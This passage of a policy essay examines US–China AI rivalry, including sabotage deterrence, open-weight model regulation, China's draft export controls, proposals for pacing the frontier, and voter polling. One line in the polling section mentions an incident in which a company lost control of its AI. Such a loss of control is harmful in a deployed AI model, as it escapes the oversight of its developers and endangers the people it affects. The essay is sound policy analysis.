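The three call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. They expect each country to hold back because it knows the others could disable its project. They consider a Manhattan Project for AI a bad plan because rivals would notice a project that large and act against it before it was finished.

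Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted in 2025 that the nuclear comparison holds or that countries could count on sabotage to work. Under nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Sabotage has to happen before the project is finished, when intelligence about its progress is uncertain. A government might act too late if it waited for proof, or could start a war by acting on a false alarm.

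Sabotage might also gain little time. Suppose that better chips and algorithms make a project's computing ten times as effective each year. Destroying half of its chips would then set it back by about 3.6 months, and destroying 90 per cent would set it back by a year. If the chips were spread evenly across ten sites, destroying one site would delay the project by only about 17 days. The delay would be longer if the attack also killed researchers or cut off electricity, and shorter if the project could quickly replace its chips. A rival that was four months behind might still think it worthwhile to destroy half of the chips.

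The argument is stronger against a dangerous lead than against a merger. China would have the same motive to attack a private American company that was about to reach superintelligence. But a government that owned a single project couldn't deny responsibility for its aims. To reassure its rivals, it would have to show them enough to convince them that it wasn't seeking dominance, and secrecy would make that difficult.

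### An international project after the September summit

An international project that included China would remove the motive for sabotage, but it would need much more trust than the two governments have shown. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* describes the result as a consultation framework and a crisis line, and notes that the two countries had already committed to keep nuclear arsenals under human command.

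These steps are useful, but they require much less than a shared project would. A crisis line lets officials explain an accident without requiring either side to reveal its models, admit inspectors or slow its research. The Baruch Plan failed over demands of that kind. A joint AGI project would demand even more, because each country would have to give up its own frontier training.

The two governments are also building separate institutions. Atlantic Council analysts report that 29 countries established the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization the day before Xi opened a major AI conference in the city on 17 July. The G7 had met with the heads of AI companies a few weeks earlier. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists these meetings beside the United Nations' first global dialogue on AI, which all 193 member states could attend. That forum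 includes both powers, but a body that large could hardly run a secure research project.

Narrower agreements are more likely. In a July statement on open-weight models, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-assisted biological attacks. But he also wants the United States to keep powerful chips from China. These controls would preserve an American lead, which might make it easier for the United States to slow down, but they also give China a reason to doubt that the cooperation is for its benefit.

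AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with American regulation may be good, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. A country that already inspects its own companies could offer working inspection methods in a negotiation. But its companies would object that they were slowing down before their foreign rivals had promised anything.

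### The coalition for open weights

Wide deployment has powerful supporters in American business. Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, SpaceX and OpenAI signed the industry letter of 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, but Anthropic didn't. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, counts more than 230 signatories besides Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta.

The signatories concede that open weights carry risks. They argue that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure, and that defenders need models comparable to those their attackers use. They ask the government to help start-ups and researchers obtain computing power, to invest in shared data and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want it to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying of closed models.

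OpenAI's and Google's signatures are less surprising because the letter doesn't oblige a company to publish its own best model. Many other signatories sell chips, cloud services or software, and cheap models increase demand for what they sell.

Smaller businesses have a more direct interest. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* quotes a letter of 22 July from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies. It cites a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. Founders in Y Combinator's network aren't typical of American business, but they are organised and a ban would affect them immediately.

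Even the companies that compete with open-weight models disagree about limiting them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a reporter on 23 July that he didn't support a ban on Chinese models, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). Dean Ball, a strategist at the same company, warned of "full AI communism". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes his claim that open weights would eliminate the investment needed to advance the frontier. It argues that if customers will pay a premium for the best model, free substitutes are little threat to it, and if they won't, its developers have lost a fair competition. This reply is sound about profits, but it doesn't address models that are too dangerous to release.

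Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever wanted a ban. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He proposed stricter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, closed or open.

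### Washington's treatment of Chinese models

The White House has supported open-weight models in general while treating Chinese ones as a threat. Rogin and Frankel recall in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan said open models had "geostrategic value" because they might become global standards. They report that most American officials now see the spread of Chinese models as a threat but can't agree on a response. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wants the United States to compete with its own open models.

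Others in Washington prefer restrictions. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* summarises a report by Axios on the options officials have considered since 2025:

- They could place Chinese developers on a sanctions list.
- They could issue security warnings about possible back doors.
- They could make American companies liable for the Chinese models they host.

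One source close to the government said the actual process was slower and worked through purchasing rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure. Ball had similarly predicted that enough legal risk would make banks and hospitals give up Chinese models, while large cloud companies would keep offering them to start-ups.

Such pressure is easier to achieve than a law, because no single decision provokes a vote or a lawsuit. It is aimed at dependence on China and would reduce the influence of Chinese developers on American business, but it would limit wide deployment only incidentally. It would do little to prevent misuse, since criminals don't follow purchasing rules, and it wouldn't restrict American open-weight models.

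### Beijing's two aims

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, so Beijing may have more influence than Washington over the future of wide deployment. In his speech on 17 July, Xi urged countries to encourage openness and sharing. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* gives three strategic reasons for this policy: open weights protect China against American limits on computing, help its chip makers, and spread its technical standards to developing countries.

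In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Xi's second theme was security and control. The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights but hasn't, so it must have judged the risk from models like Kimi K3 acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change that judgment, because the state already watches its own internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to prompt a crackdown.

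Chinese officials were already considering limits before Xi spoke. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss overseas access to their most advanced models. The options included banning their public release. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, concluded in July that both governments planned to restrict open weights.

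The Chinese draft appeared on 16 October. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that it would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list, banning the export of 14 and requiring a licence for the other 26. Companies had to start registering such exports immediately, before the rules were final. ChinaTalk found no such interim requirement in earlier revisions, and thinks the government wants better information before it decides what to license.

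Twenty-three of the technologies concern AI. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the rules would cover models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Important data is data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, adds a threshold of 10^26 computing operations and describes the technical thresholds as separate from the data rule. Under the first version, a developer might avoid the rules by leaving important data out of training.

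The size threshold would cover Kimi K3 but not the smaller DeepSeek V4-Pro, unless V4-Pro ranked in the top ten. The computing threshold would be much harder for K3 to reach. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per training token. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so its developer, Moonshot, would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Moonshot reported using 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2. Developers can therefore train a large model and stay far below the computing threshold if the model activates only a small part of itself at a time.

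The draft would exempt technology that is already public, and exports involving open-source AI might get automatic licences. Access rented over the internet would also remain unrestricted. The government could leave current practice almost unchanged or use the same rules to keep the next large model in the country. The consultation closed on 15 November. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS interprets the draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for open-weight models.

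If China did stop publishing its best models, open models could quickly fall further behind closed ones, since no other country has recently released open weights as capable as China's. This would make restrictions more workable for everyone. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if the United States considers models as capable as Mythos risky, China won't want them to be open either. The two governments could then adopt similar limits without a treaty, each for its own security.

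### What a ban could reach

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Jennifer Tridgell, Chinmayi Sharma and John Speed Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could carry it out, and how it would affect countries that want control of their own technology. The answers depend on which step the government tries to control.

| Target | What a government could do | What it would miss |
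|---|---|---|
| Publication | Require a licence before a developer releases weights | Foreign developers and models already public |
| Hosting | Punish companies that store or run forbidden models | Hosts abroad and people with their own servers |
| Chips | Limit who can buy or rent advanced chips | Smuggled chips and models small enough to need few |
| Downloaded copies | Forbid possession or use | Anyone who keeps a copy privately |

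Requiring a licence to publish model weights is most useful before the first release, when only the developer has them. In the United States, this requirement might conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that courts have consistently treated computer code as protected expression. The 1999 encryption ruling is weaker support for this claim, because the court later withdrew it. Weights are also harder to classify than code, because no person writes them and nobody can read an argument in them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections anyway.

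The US government has avoided the question so far. Its January 2025 export rule covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights, and in May 2025 the Trump administration began to withdraw the rule.

The largest models are easiest to control at the hosting step, because most of their users depend on a few hosts. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a ban could cover Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Criminals could still get the weights elsewhere, but fewer people would have them, and honest businesses would stop using them. The article favours banning models that have failed a safety assessment over banning a whole category of models.

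Amodei objects that a ban on business use would miss the people he worries about, because terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. The two positions concern different rules. Forbidding a bank to use a model would not hinder a terrorist, but forbidding cloud companies to run it could. The second rule works only if cloud companies check what their customers are running. A host in another country could ignore the ban unless its own government adopted one.

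**Chips.** Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the danger from open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate because governments can count them and a shortage limits both the training of new models and the use of large ones. Amodei believes that China can't build better models than the United States without American chips, because its own production is limited. But chip controls restrict everything a country does with AI, including harmless open releases as well as dangerous ones, and they give a rival a strong reason to build its own chip factories.

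A ban has almost no effect on downloaded copies. Anyone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes in about three and a half hours and store them on a single hard disk. The Atlantic Council raises further cases that a ban would have to settle: an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, a start-up that has improved one, and a version of that improved model on a server in Europe. A law that covered every model derived from a banned one would also ban thousands of harmless products, but a developer could get around a narrower law with a little retraining.

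A ban could therefore delay most people's access to a new, very large model, especially if China cooperated. It would be least effective against small models. A government that wants to control open weights has to decide whether to restrict them before they are published, so it needs tests good enough to justify the decision.

### Proposals between the extremes

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation:

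- Developers must assess the risks of their models.
- They must submit to testing and auditing.
- Embedded evaluators must be able to see the work from inside the company.
- The law must set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with little human involvement.
- The government must pace the frontier.

The AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating when developers, within a country or internationally, may build AI above a given level of capability. Such a rule at the national level would leave the companies separate but remove much of their reason to hurry, as the common rule does in Gan's model.

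The first three principles build on earlier proposals. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, would have developers publish their test results, issue regular risk reports and engage an independent evaluator. Federal law would override state law only on those safety functions. Speed limits are much harder for Congress to assess. A legislator can check whether a company has published a report, but would have to trust experts on how fast AI research is going and how fast is too fast.

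Amodei calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian governments to build advanced AI first. That concern also limits how much his own plan can slow American companies. If they are six months ahead, a rule that slows them by more than that needs either Chinese participation or chip controls strong enough to slow China too. His company, Anthropic, would also help shape the rules that govern its competitors. It already follows some of the proposed practices, so complying would be easier for it than for a company starting from nothing.

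Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, can make companies wary of working together even on safety. The leading AI developers are asking Congress for a safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes that, in exchange, any company using this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators have tested them for danger.

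This would keep the newest models in a few hands and spread somewhat older ones widely, much as Toner recommends. It could win support from both sides, since the companies want the safe harbour and businesses want American open models. The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, because they must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and old enough not to reveal the companies' best methods.

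The capability lag leaves little time to delay American releases. If Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, an American release more than seven months behind would attract few users, so evaluators and defenders would have to finish their work within that time. Delaying releases would be easier if China held back its own best models, but the argument for competing with them would then be weaker.

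Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further, with a bill to ban superintelligence. A ban that also bound the government would rule out both Aschenbrenner's national project and Altman's plan to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. People would still have to choose how to manage the weaker systems that remained legal. Lawmakers would also have to define when training must stop. Because nobody can observe superintelligence before it exists, they would probably use measurable signs such as computing power or test scores.

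### What American voters want

Pollsters have found strong support for regulation, but they haven't asked people to choose between a single project and wide deployment. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan pollster, asked whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which focuses on American competitiveness, asked people to choose between safety rules and speed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, asked when developers should build AI that surpasses humans.

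| Pollster and dates | Adults in the United States | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 | 58 per cent feared too little regulation and 21 per cent too much |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 | 80 per cent wanted to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly; 9 per cent preferred speed even with fewer rules |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 | 64 per cent said superhuman AI should wait until it is proved safe and controllable, or never be built |

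The wording of the polls limits what they show. Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, which many people care about because of fraud and privacy, so it doesn't show that 80 per cent would slow AI to prevent a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's figure counts both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe. Sanders and Casar could fairly claim the first group as supporters, but the second might prefer Amodei's approach or even a carefully supervised national project.

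All three polls also predate the attack on Hugging Face and the June order against Anthropic. Those events could have changed opinion in different directions, since a company lost control of its AI in the first and a government suddenly cut people off from the AI they used in the second. Voters who want stricter rules may still distrust the officials who would write them, and a politician who proposed a single project would be asking for much more trust than one who proposed safety tests.
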